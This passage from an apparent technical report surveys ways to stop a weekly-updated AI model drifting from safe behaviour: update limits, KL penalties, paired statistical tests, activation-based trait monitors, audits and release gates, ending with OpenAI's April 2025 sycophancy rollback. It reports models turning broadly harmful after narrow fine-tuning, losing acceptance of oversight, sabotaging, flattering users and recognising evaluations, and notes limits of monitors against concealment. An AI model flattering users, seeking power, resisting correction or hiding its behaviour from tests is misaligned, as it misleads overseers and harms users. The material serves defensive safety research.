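The calculation in step 3 needs at most about four times the compute of running the model normally, because the method works with ranges instead of trying out individual versions. In step 4, the box kept growing for as long as the researchers let the process run, but the boxes most useful for learning the next task came early. Later growth went mostly to weights that hardly affect the output. The researchers therefore save several boxes along the way and choose among them.

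So far the guarantee covers only the test items. To extend it to all inputs of the same kind, the developer has to allow for an unlucky sample. When scores lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(1/β) / 2N), where N is the number of items and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. A margin of 3 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 1,665 items, and a margin of 1 point takes 14,979. With the 3-point margin, a developer who wants to guarantee 90% accuracy needs a worst-case accuracy of 93% on the sample. The calculation also requires the items to be a random sample of the inputs, so it would not hold for a hand-picked set of hard cases, even though that might be a better test.

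Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried the method on image classifiers that learned two new categories at a time. On handwritten digits, over 100 runs, a small network with two convolutional layers and one further layer roughly matched established methods for preventing forgetting. Most of those methods offer no guarantee. InterContiNet, an earlier method that does, tended to have its permitted ranges collapse, which left the model little room to learn. On colour photographs, they updated only the final part of a larger network. They also used language models from OpenAI and others, but kept them frozen and trained only one layer on top to recognise hate speech or to judge whether text was positive or negative. These updates sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new task, and the guaranteed minimum accuracy on the old task was high enough to be useful.

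A large box of allowed weight values helps little if it leaves no room in the directions the next task needs. In one digit experiment, the model reached 20% accuracy on its second task. Using a small sample of the future task to choose which weights to free raised accuracy to 73%, while the best result without such a sample was 39%. Weekly batching would help because last week's conversations are a fair sample of next week's.

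The main obstacle for large models is depth. The calculated ranges widen with each layer, so even small allowed changes to the early layers make the final ranges too wide for the guarantee to hold. The method therefore lets early layers change very little, and in a deep enough network they are effectively frozen. Language models have dozens of layers, and nobody has yet shown a useful guarantee of this kind for all the weights of one.

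The guarantee also applies only to an average. If the invented assistant received 1,000 harmful requests a day and its developer could guarantee that it would refuse at least 97% of them, it could still give 30 harmful answers a day, all on the same subject.

### Applying the guarantee to actions

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to agents that learn by trial and error. The developer must be able to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation. In Frozen Lake, one of the test environments, an agent must reach a goal on a small grid without falling into holes. The method lists the safe moves from every square next to a hole, then builds a box of weights in which the agent's preferred move from each of those squares is always safe.

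The agent's most likely move must be safe if the safe moves together have enough probability. Suppose three of the four moves from a square are safe. If they have more than 75% of the probability in total, at least one has more than 25%, while the unsafe move has less than 25%. With k safe moves, the threshold is k/(k + 1).

The agents first learned one layout and then adapted to another with the holes in different places. The table gives their results on the original layout after adapting, averaged over ten runs. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common method, penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task without forbidding them.

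| Method | Dangerous squares handled safely | Attempts with no unsafe move | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 88% | 10% | 0.00 |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

All three methods earned full reward on the new layout. After ordinary retraining, an agent that handled 88% of the dangerous squares correctly still failed on 90% of its attempts, because one mistake on the usual route was enough to fail. A small average change can therefore be misleading.

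In the other environment, where agents collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, SafeAdapt again acted safely in every dangerous situation and did as well on the new task as ordinary retraining. However, its reward on the original task fell from 1.96 to 0.91. On the largest version of Frozen Lake, an eight-by-eight grid, it did slightly worse than the other methods on the new task.

Anisimov and colleagues could give such a strong guarantee because the grid has a finite number of squares and the agent always takes its most likely action. But nobody can list every request a coding assistant might receive, and language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they will sometimes give an unlikely bad answer.

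### Keeping updates away from safety behaviour

Other methods don't provide the guarantee but aim to keep training from interfering with safety. They can work on full-sized language models.

Gradient projection limits an update by removing part of each training step. If a developer knows which direction of change in the weights would damage an existing ability, the training algorithm can calculate each step as usual, subtract the part that lies along that direction, and apply the rest. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use this method to protect a model's general abilities while training it to be safer. They estimate the directions from small sets of general questions and recalculate them at regular intervals. With two stages of safety training, the average improvement across their safety and general tests rose from 33.98% to 42.74% for the open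 model Qwen2.5-7B, and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama 3.1-8B.

A developer of a system that learns after release would need to reverse this, protecting refusals and honesty while the model learns new skills. The calculation is the same, but Sun and colleagues did not set out to test that use, and Springer and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect trouble with it. They argue that even if training starts at right angles to the safety directions, the gradient turns as the weights change, and under certain conditions it turns towards those directions. The distance moved in those directions then grows with the square of training time, and the loss of safety grows with the square of that distance. The loss therefore grows with the fourth power of training time, so training for twice as long would multiply it by sixteen.

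This is a lower bound that holds early in training, and their main experiments tested other parts of the theory. They found that sensitivity to safety training was concentrated in a few directions. When they updated all the weights, a score for an update's overlap with those directions mostly separated damaging datasets from harmless ones, but the score did not work well for add-on weights. The practical advice is to recalculate the protected directions often, as Sun and colleagues do, rather than measure them once from the reference version.

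Sample selection avoids these calculations by choosing which examples the model learns from. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the size of each training example's gradient and found that examples with large gradients did the most damage to safety. Their method drops examples whose error is unusually high or low, then keeps the 20% of the batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median.

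They trained three models on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. After each stage they sent each model 520 harmful requests and counted the unsafe replies. The table gives the average over the four stages.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
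| KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Separate directions for each task (O-LoRA) | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Sample selection | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

The averages cover large differences between stages, but sample selection performed best on all three models. It increased training time by about half. Bach and colleagues also tried gradient clipping, which shortens any step that is too long. On Qwen2.5, clipping reduced unsafe replies only to 31.2%. It makes the model move more slowly but in the same direction, so it helped much less than leaving out the examples responsible.

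The examples with large gradients were mostly tasks with very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, such as classifying a text, and were not obviously harmful. The models usually wrote longer replies, so they had to change a lot to match the short answers. After release, a correction to a mistake that the assistant makes repeatedly might also produce a large gradient. The filter could then discard some of the lessons that users most want the assistant to learn.

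### When a small change has a large effect

The main objection to update limits is that the size of a weight change poorly predicts the size of its effect. The clearest example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then began misbehaving on subjects unrelated to code, for example by suggesting self-harm in response to an everyday lifestyle question.

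*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Soligo and colleagues that makes the objection much stronger. A model needs a smaller weight change to become harmful in general than to become harmful only in the narrow way its training data shows. A limit on weight distance could therefore make matters worse. If the limit rules out the narrow change but allows the broad one, training can reduce its error only by making the model harmful in general.

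Das and colleagues cite evidence that safety training changes a model's weights very little. A limit loose enough to allow useful learning may therefore also let an update undo that training, including the model's refusals.

Behaviour can also change suddenly. Bach and colleagues draw on a study by Peng and colleagues, who found that safe models sit in a "safety basin". Small random changes to the weights make little difference inside the basin, but safety collapses abruptly at the edge, whereas a model's other abilities decline gradually. This partly supports a total limit, since a model well inside the basin has some room to move. But random changes are a weak test of where the edge lies, because training doesn't move the weights at random.

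A model's behaviour can change suddenly even when its weights change gradually. Suppose a model always gives its most likely answer, and each night of learning lowers the score for refusing a certain request by the same small amount. The model keeps refusing until the score for complying is higher, and then its answer changes overnight. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar effect in very small models, where a smooth change produced sharp jumps in output when scores were converted into probabilities. Damage that follows the fourth-power law of Springer and colleagues would also look sudden, since it stays close to zero for some time and then rises steeply. A developer who sets a limit by watching for the first signs of trouble may therefore see none until most of the safe margin is gone.

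### Limits on outputs

The best reply to this objection is to limit changes in outputs instead of weights. Kaczér and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful material from one field at a time. During training, one version of the method penalized KL divergence from the original model, and another penalized changes in the numbers passed between the model's layers. They then asked 24 general questions, in eight topics and three formats, and used another model to judge the answers. The table shows the share of answers that were harmful but coherent.

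| Training material | No penalty | Penalty on internal activity | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 26.8% | 2.2% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 20.2% | 1.6% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 24.4% | 2.0% |

The KL penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 90% or more in every field, while the penalty on internal activity had almost no effect. Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is consistent, and a larger model gave similar results. The KL penalty also stopped the model from learning an artificial task in which arithmetic signs swapped meanings, though it didn't interfere with learning to answer questions in Faroese.

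A penalty on divergence is weaker than a limit, because a strong enough reward can outweigh it during training. A developer who wants a limit has to measure the finished candidate's divergence and reject the candidate if the divergence is too high. The penalty also has to stay on throughout training. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found that broad misalignment returned after a small amount of training without it.

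The results from Bach and colleagues are much less encouraging. Their KL penalty hardly reduced unsafe replies on any of the three models, and on Qwen3 it was slightly worse than no penalty. On a broader set of attacks, Llama 3.1 gave unsafe replies 27.8% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 27.7% of the time after fine-tuning with the penalty.

The choice of prompts most likely explains the difference. Kaczér and colleagues measured divergence on their training data, so the penalty worked directly against the harmful answers that were causing the problem. Bach and colleagues trained on mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. A model can keep its answers to mathematics problems almost unchanged while becoming more willing to help with a crime, and a penalty measured only on the mathematics will not prevent this. The strength of the penalty may also have differed, so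 this comparison can't establish the cause. But Springer and colleagues make the same point in their theory, where the loss of a safety skill equals the KL divergence on the prompts that call for that skill, which may be quite unlike the training prompts.

A developer should therefore measure divergence on a fixed set of prompts, including harmful requests, that covers the behaviour reviewers care about, as well as on the data the system is learning from. The invented assistant could have one limit for ordinary coding requests, where the developer wants the answers to improve, and a much tighter one for requests it should refuse. Both would apply to the total change since the reference version. Weight distance is still worth recording because it takes almost no computation, and an unusually large jump is a reason to look more closely.

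Even a good set of prompts can miss changes that appear only on other prompts. Suppose the invented assistant has learned to behave badly when a certain phrase appears, which happens in one conversation in 100,000, or 70 conversations a week. If the developer compares the old and new versions on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from users' conversations, there is only about a one in ten chance that any of them contains the phrase. Even if one does, it would barely change the average divergence.

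## Testing a batch for changed values

A candidate can stay within every update limit and still become less honest, or more likely to help with malware, on prompts the developer didn't measure. To find such changes, reviewers ask the candidate and an earlier version the same questions and compare the answers. But a language model's answers to the same question vary from run to run, so reviewers have to tell real changes from noise.

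*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen set of test cases, including past failures, that runs automatically whenever the model, its prompts or its documents change. *RADE* (2026) adds a fresh set for each update and proposes a simple first measurement, the share of requests whose type of outcome changed, for example from a refusal to an answer. Suppose the invented assistant's reviewers send 1,000 requests to both versions. The candidate answers 30 that the previous release refused, and refuses 10 that it answered. The refusal rate has fallen by only 2 percentage points, but the outcome has changed for 40 requests, few enough for a reviewer to read them all. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) criticises the usual comparison of average scores because it hides changes on individual questions.

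Some of the 40 will have changed by chance. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Liu and Han in which coding agents repeated a set of hard tasks with nothing changed. In the median case, 13% of the tasks flipped between pass and fail.

### Separating change from noise

Part of the noise comes from the choice of questions. If each version answers its own random set, one may get easier questions. Giving both versions the same questions, known as pairing, removes much of this noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the variance of the difference between versions A and B as Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). The last term is large when both versions tend to miss the same questions. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Two releases a week apart should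 have a higher correlation, so pairing would help even more.

The rest comes from the model's own randomness, which reviewers can reduce by asking each question several times and averaging. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that this randomness usually outweighs the noise from the choice of questions, and that pairing plus averaging can detect differences several times smaller. Miller combines both sources in a formula for the smallest difference a test can reliably find:

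2.8 × √((ω² + σ²_A/K + σ²_B/K) / n)

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of answers each version gives to each question. The σ² terms are the random variation in each version's answers, and ω² is how much the real difference between the versions varies from question to question. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even unlimited answers would only bring it down to about 6.6, because ω² doesn't shrink with K, so reviewers need more questions to detect a smaller difference.

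The questions also have to be independent. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and accounting for the shared passages tripled the margin of error.

A null test checks the whole procedure. The reviewers run one version twice and compare the runs as if they came from different models. The difference should be zero within the margin of error. If, over repeated tests, it falls outside a 95% margin much more often than one time in twenty, the margin is too narrow or something besides the model has changed between runs.

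Things other than the batch often change between tests. Many tests use a second language model as a judge to score the answers, and judges change too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-4o as the judge that showed a strong effect in all eight runs in May 2026 but in none of eight identical runs in June, under the same version name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a hosted model's behaviour shifted between June and August although its version was pinned. One measure of bias halved while a closely related one stayed the same.

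Reviewers should run this week's candidate, the previous release and the reference version together on the same servers and score all three with one judge, instead of comparing the candidate with scores they saved when they approved the reference version. The developer has to keep the old versions in working order for this.

### How small a change Kaplan's test could find

Kaplan built a test of this kind and tried it on models deliberately made to drift (*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, 2026). The test adapts the method of Kaplan's earlier *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), which compared cheaper ways of running a model.

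Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can work through a question in writing before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which answers straight away. Each run used answers to the same 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers varied from none to all, and the rest were correct. Kaplan then compared each model with the version trained only on correct answers, so that any difference came from the harmful content and not from fine-tuning itself.

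There were three sets of test questions:

- Self-interest: does the model turn down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't need? (30 questions, each in six paraphrases)
- Oversight: does it accept being stopped or modified? (30 questions, each in six paraphrases)
- Harmful requests: does it refuse them? (35 questions from a public benchmark)

Each version answered every question twice, and a third model labelled the replies. On self-interest, the null test found a difference between the two runs in 2 of 40 cases, about what chance would produce. The labelling model accounted for 2 to 16% of the noise. Most of the rest came from the tested models' own randomness, so asking more questions would have helped much more than using a better labelling model.

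Kaplan states the test's precision as the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change it would find 80% of the time. This equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the usual 5% significance threshold and 0.84 for the 80% detection rate. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
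|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% harmful against all correct | 3.2 points | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 25% harmful against all correct | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama, all correct against the original model | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

Across the comparisons Kaplan lists, self-interest drift had to reach about 3 points to be detected in the best case and 6.5 to 11 in the noisier ones. For harmful requests, the drift had to reach 11 to 23 points. Reviewers probably care most about whether a model refuses harmful requests, and a test of 35 questions could miss a model that had started complying with one more request in ten.

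The 3-point figure looks better than it should because Qwen, with reasoning on, gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, so its scores hardly varied. Kaplan advises writing questions on which a model scores some distance from both ends of the scale, so that a change in either direction can show, even though scores are noisier in that range.

### Drift that reasoning hid

Kaplan found the largest effect when asking Qwen the same questions with its reasoning switched off. The table shows, in percentage points, how the share of desired answers on self-interest differs from that of the version trained only on correct advice.

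| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not trained | not trained | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

When 75% of the training data was harmful, the test detected no change with Qwen's reasoning on and a 30-point fall with it off, although the weights were identical. The same model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

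In a separate run, just 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off in mid-thought, hid most of the change, reducing the 75% version's drift from 20.9 points to 4.7. Kaplan checked whether the model was reasoning to a bad conclusion and then giving a good answer, and found this in under 2% of replies. Filling the reasoning phase with rows of dots also seemed to hide some of the drift, though the evidence for that is weaker. One explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mostly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning restores some of the effect of the original safety training.

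Developers can change how much a model reasons, and may do so for reasons unrelated to its values, as Anthropic did when it lowered the default amount in Claude Code in spring 2026. If a model's good behaviour depends on reasoning, a change like that could expose in a day drift that had built up over months. Reviewers should test a reasoning model with and without reasoning and report both results.

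Most of what a real product learns from is harmless, so Kaplan's correct-advice versions matter here as well. With reasoning off, the Qwen version trained only on good medical advice refused harmful requests 31 points less often than the original model, and the Llama version refused them 19 points less often. These were side observations on a noisy 35-question test, but they agree with earlier work on harmless fine-tuning.

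Averaging across traits can also hide drift. In a preliminary run, Kaplan measured seven traits in a version of Qwen trained entirely on harmful advice. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, but the self-interest score worsened by about 18. Reviewers therefore need a separate result for each trait.

The study covers two small models, two training topics (risky financial advice had similar effects) and short chats. Most versions came from a single training run. The share of harmful data it used is also far higher than a week of ordinary use is likely to contain, so weekly drift in a real product would probably be smaller and harder to find.

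### The previous release and the reference version

Suppose the invented assistant loses 1 point a week on some trait, and its test has a minimum detectable drift of 3.2 points. The table shows the chance that the weekly test flags the loss for each version the reviewers might compare the candidate with.

| Releases since the reference version | Loss since previous release | Chance of a flag | Loss since reference version | Chance of a flag |
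|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 14% | 1 point | 14% |
| 2 | 1 point | 14% | 2 points | 42% |
| 3 | 1 point | 14% | 3 points | 75% |
| 4 | 1 point | 14% | 4 points | 94% |

A comparison with the previous release finds no change in six weeks out of seven, and its occasional flags are hard to distinguish from false alarms, which an unchanged model would trigger one week in twenty. A comparison with the reference version reveals the loss after about four weeks. If nobody made this second comparison, the assistant would lose 13 points by the end of a quarter with no clearly alarming week. A limit on total distance from the reference version also guards against this slow drift, but it doesn't identify which trait has changed.

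To catch a 1-point loss in the week it happens, the test would need a minimum detectable drift of about 0.8 points. That is a quarter of the 3.2 points detectable with 30 questions, so it takes sixteen times as many questions, or 480. On a noisier trait, where 30 questions give a minimum detectable drift of 8 points, comparison with the reference version would reveal a loss of 1 point a week only after about eight weeks. Detecting a single week's loss would take at least 1,920 questions.

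Testing ten traits with 480 questions each, in six paraphrases with two answers apiece, takes 57,600 replies. Testing three versions, each with reasoning on and off, brings the total to 345,600, which is only about a third of what the assistant handles in a day. Writing 4,800 good questions takes more effort than running them. Kaplan personally reviewed all 60 questions written for the study, partly to make sure that no reasonable reviewer would dispute the right answer.

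Medical statistics gives a good reason to compare a batch with the previous release, even though the reference version catches slow drift. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated diagnostic software whose maker keeps proposing updates, to look for bio-creep. This term from drug trials means the gradual decline that sets in when each new product only has to be about as good as the last.

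The software had two scores, the share of sick patients it identified and the share of healthy patients it cleared. An update could be up to 5 points worse on one if it was better on the other. In one simulation, each update lost 2.5 points on one score and gained 1.25 on the other, and the scores switched roles with each update, so every two updates lowered both. A rule that tested each update only against the last approved version let both scores fall well below their starting values.

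Testing only against the first version also failed in a simulation where the updates improved for a while and then rose and fell in quality. Once the software had improved a lot, an update could lose most of the gain and still beat the original, so the rule hardly did better than approving everything. The rules that worked required each update to pass a comparison with every version approved so far. They were slower to accept good updates, and when every update was a large improvement, the final model was about 4 points worse than under the looser rule.

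In the invented example, comparing the candidate with the previous release will catch a sudden loss of a recent improvement if the loss is large. A slow loss can get past both comparisons until the candidate falls below the reference version. To see it sooner, the reviewers would have to compare the candidate with the releases in between.

Feng and colleagues also required the maker to show that an update was not much worse. A test that finds no drift has not shown this. Kaplan therefore reports, for every result of "no change", how large a change the test could have missed. Llama's correct-advice version scored 2.2 points below the original on self-interest, which is within the noise, but the test could not rule out a fall of 8.6 points. For Qwen with reasoning on and 75% harmful data, it could rule out anything much over 3 points.

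### Twenty tests a week

If the reviewers compare ten traits with both earlier versions, they run 20 tests a week. At the 5% level, an average of one test a week will flag a change even if the assistant never changes. Reviewers who investigate a false alarm every week will soon stop investigating carefully.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the 20 tests, so that each uses a threshold of 0.25%. False alarms then fall to between two and three a year, but real changes become harder to find. The minimum detectable drift rises from 2.8 standard errors to about 3.9, which for a test that could detect a drift of 3.2 points means a new minimum of 4.4. Lowering the minimum to 3.2 points again takes nearly twice as many questions.

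Another way to limit false alarms is to repeat any test that raises a flag, using new questions. Only about one false alarm in twenty would be flagged again, which again leaves two or three a year. Repeating takes far fewer questions than correcting every test in advance, and it fits within the four spare days of the weekly schedule. However, both tests would flag a real change exactly as large as the minimum detectable drift only 64% of the time, because each detects it 80% of the time.

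Feng and colleagues set a fixed allowance for errors, and each test uses up part of it. The allowance is restored after a set period or, in one version, when the maker proves a real improvement. Ignoring the number of comparisons can have a large effect. When *evalci* (2026) corrected for it in a public ranking of language models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models stopped being significant.

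Missing answers can also distort the count. Liu and colleagues recommend recording four results (pass, fail, unknown and not run), never counting missing evidence as a pass, and setting the criteria before anyone tunes candidates to meet them. In Kaplan's main experiment, the version trained on correct advice hit its token limit at least once on 30% of the questions, and the fully harmful version on 40%. Kaplan discarded the unfinished attempts and asked again. A later experiment suggested that the longest chains of reasoning showed more drift, so discarding them probably made the models look better than they were.

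### Reading the model's internal state

A developer can also look for drift in a model's activations, the lists of numbers it produces between its layers as it processes text, without asking it targeted questions. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait such as honesty or flattery, and measure how far training has moved the model along it. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced a version of this method, called persona vectors, in 2025.

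Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, turned the idea into a monitor with seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, flattery and confidence. The monitor works in four steps:

1. For each trait, give the original model five system prompts that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite, each paired with the same 30 questions.
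2. Subtract the average activations for the second group from those for the first. The result is the trait's direction.
3. At each checkpoint, run 115 neutral prompts and measure how far the average activations have moved along each of the seven directions since the original model.
4. Feed the seven numbers to a small statistical model that predicts how often the checkpoint will give badly misaligned answers, and flag the checkpoint if the prediction is above 6%.

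Nghiem and colleagues trained the statistical model on four fine-tuning datasets and tested it on three others, using four open models of seven to nine billion parameters. The statistical model missed four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones. A monitor that used only the overall size of the weight change missed half of the dangerous checkpoints, which is more evidence that weight distance is a poor measure of drift.

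The monitor rarely gave early warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it fired before the model's answers crossed the 6% line four times, at the same checkpoint sixteen times and after it four times. It is useful mainly because it takes little compute. The invented developer could run the 115 prompts on the learning copy every night and start the full tests only when the monitor raised a flag. That flag would also be the trigger for closing a batch early.

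Internal readings also revealed drift that Qwen's reasoning hid. Kaplan ran Nghiem and colleagues' published code on the same fine-tuned models. At 75% harmful data, Qwen's power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%, which matches the drift in its answers with reasoning off. But training on correct advice alone moved the reading about twice as far as the harmful content moved it beyond that point, without worsening the model's answers on self-interest. A large shift in the reading is therefore evidence that the model has changed, but to show that the change is harmful, the developer has to compare the model with a copy trained on similar harmless data.

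The method needs access to the model's activations, which the developer has but outside evaluators of a closed model, and customers who reach it over the internet, usually don't. It also needs calibration on examples of the model going wrong, so the developer has to train some misaligned copies on purpose. When Nghiem and colleagues left the harmful-advice data and one other harmful dataset out of the calibration, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. When they moved it to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without recalibrating, it missed all of them. It also failed when fine-tuning started from a model that was already misaligned, and recalibrating didn't fix this. The developer of a system that learns every week therefore has reason to calibrate on a carefully reviewed reference version, and to distrust the readings if that version turns out to have been misaligned.

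### What the tests miss

A test can only find drift in the traits it covers. Das and colleagues built a drift test of 10,000 one-line prompts, half harmless and half harmful. A developer could use it to measure refusals very precisely but would learn almost nothing about whether the model admits its mistakes or accepts being shut down. OpenAI's release checks had no test for flattery when it released the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

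Open-ended auditing partly addresses this because the auditors don't fix the questions in advance. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated auditing agent examine three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The auditors identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing, and sabotage is a much bigger change than a week's drift, so this result shows only that an audit can find gross faults that nobody wrote a question for.

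Some changes appear only in certain settings. Kaplan reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart and under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Short questions might not have shown this. Kaplan also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave a misaligned model more safety training on chat prompts. It then looked well behaved in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A coding assistant does most of its work as an agent, so its reviewers need to test it on long tasks with files and tools. A trial on a small share of users can reveal some of what these tests leave out.

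*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) describes research in which several treatments seemed to remove emergent misalignment on the standard test, but the misalignment returned when prompts resembled the original training data. Reviewers of a weekly batch should therefore use the fixed set of questions and also write some in the style of that week's conversations.

Models can also recognise tests. Kaplan had two judge models rate how much the questions looked like test questions, and the average rating was 6 out of 7. Among the self-interest questions, answers to those that looked most like tests drifted as much as answers to the rest, which suggests that recognition had little effect in this study. But Kaplan induced the drift by fine-tuning and did not study a model that hides its behaviour on purpose. With a more capable model, doubt about recognition can stop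 a review. Kaplan notes that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Questions drawn unpredictably from real conversations are harder to recognise, and the invented developer has seven million conversations a week to draw on. Internal readings may also help, but there is no evidence that either defence works against deliberate concealment.

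Screening the conversations before the learning copy trains on them is worthwhile because it can remove openly harmful material early and with little effort, but it can't replace tests of the trained model. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can pick up behavioural traits from data that shows no visible sign of them. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

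## Deciding whether to approve a batch

After three days of testing, the reviewers of the hypothetical assistant have scores on ten traits, a list of answers that changed, and the impressions of people who spent time with the candidate version. These can easily conflict, so before the results come in, the developer needs to settle who decides, what evidence they see, which findings block a release, and what happens if nobody decides in time.

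For the most severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model and its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership, who make the decision. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI also records why it accepts the remaining risk and which foreseeable conditions might make that reasoning no longer hold. Those conditions are especially useful for a system that keeps learning. If the invented developer accepts a 2-point fall in refusals because the requests were harmless, it can record that a further fall, or a fall on different requests, would reopen the decision.

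Alongside the scores, the people deciding should see which tests never finished and how large a change each test could have missed.

The gate keeps the current version unless the reviewers approve a new one. Suppose that on the third evening they still can't tell whether an apparent fall in honesty is real. They have four spare days to find out, whereas under automatic release the doubtful version would be used in a million conversations a day. Holding by default also means that the person who wants the release must resolve the doubt, rather than a sceptic having to prove harm.

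OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a related case in which the default is to pause. When monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary during model training or testing, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

The drawback of holding is that a batch can contain an urgent repair, so the developer needs a separate, quicker route for narrow fixes. For everything else, the invented developer might adopt rules like these:

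| Finding (invented example) | Action |
|---|---|
| A repeat test confirms that the candidate complies with more harmful requests than the reference version | Reject the batch |
| A repeat test confirms drift on another trait | Hold until the decider accepts the change in writing |
| A required test did not finish | Hold until it does |
| Testers object to something that no test measures | Hold until someone writes and runs a test for it |
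| Some coding tasks go worse, with no sign of changed values | Let the product team decide |

OpenAI had no rule like the one on testers' objections when it approved the flattering GPT-4o update.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update in full. The company had released five major updates to the model since May 2024. For each, its engineers tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result, so each update was a batch.

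The April batch contained changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

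Changes that are harmless individually can together make training favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal favours a frank answer and has 75% of the total weight, while the other signals favour a flattering one. A change that moves 10 percentage points of weight away from the primary signal leaves it with 65%, so the frank answer still scores higher. After three such changes it has 45%, and the flattering answer scores higher.

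OpenAI ran several kinds of check on the finished model:

- Its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress.
- In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like it.
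- Expert testers spent time talking to the model, and some said that it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and their testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of this work had produced a test that models had to pass before release. The company therefore had to decide whether to follow the good metrics or the unease of some testers, and it launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well.

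The rollout and its reversal took less than a week:

- On Thursday 24 April, OpenAI began the rollout, and it finished on Friday 25 April.
- Over the next two days, staff watched early usage and feedback. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as they expected.
- Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour.
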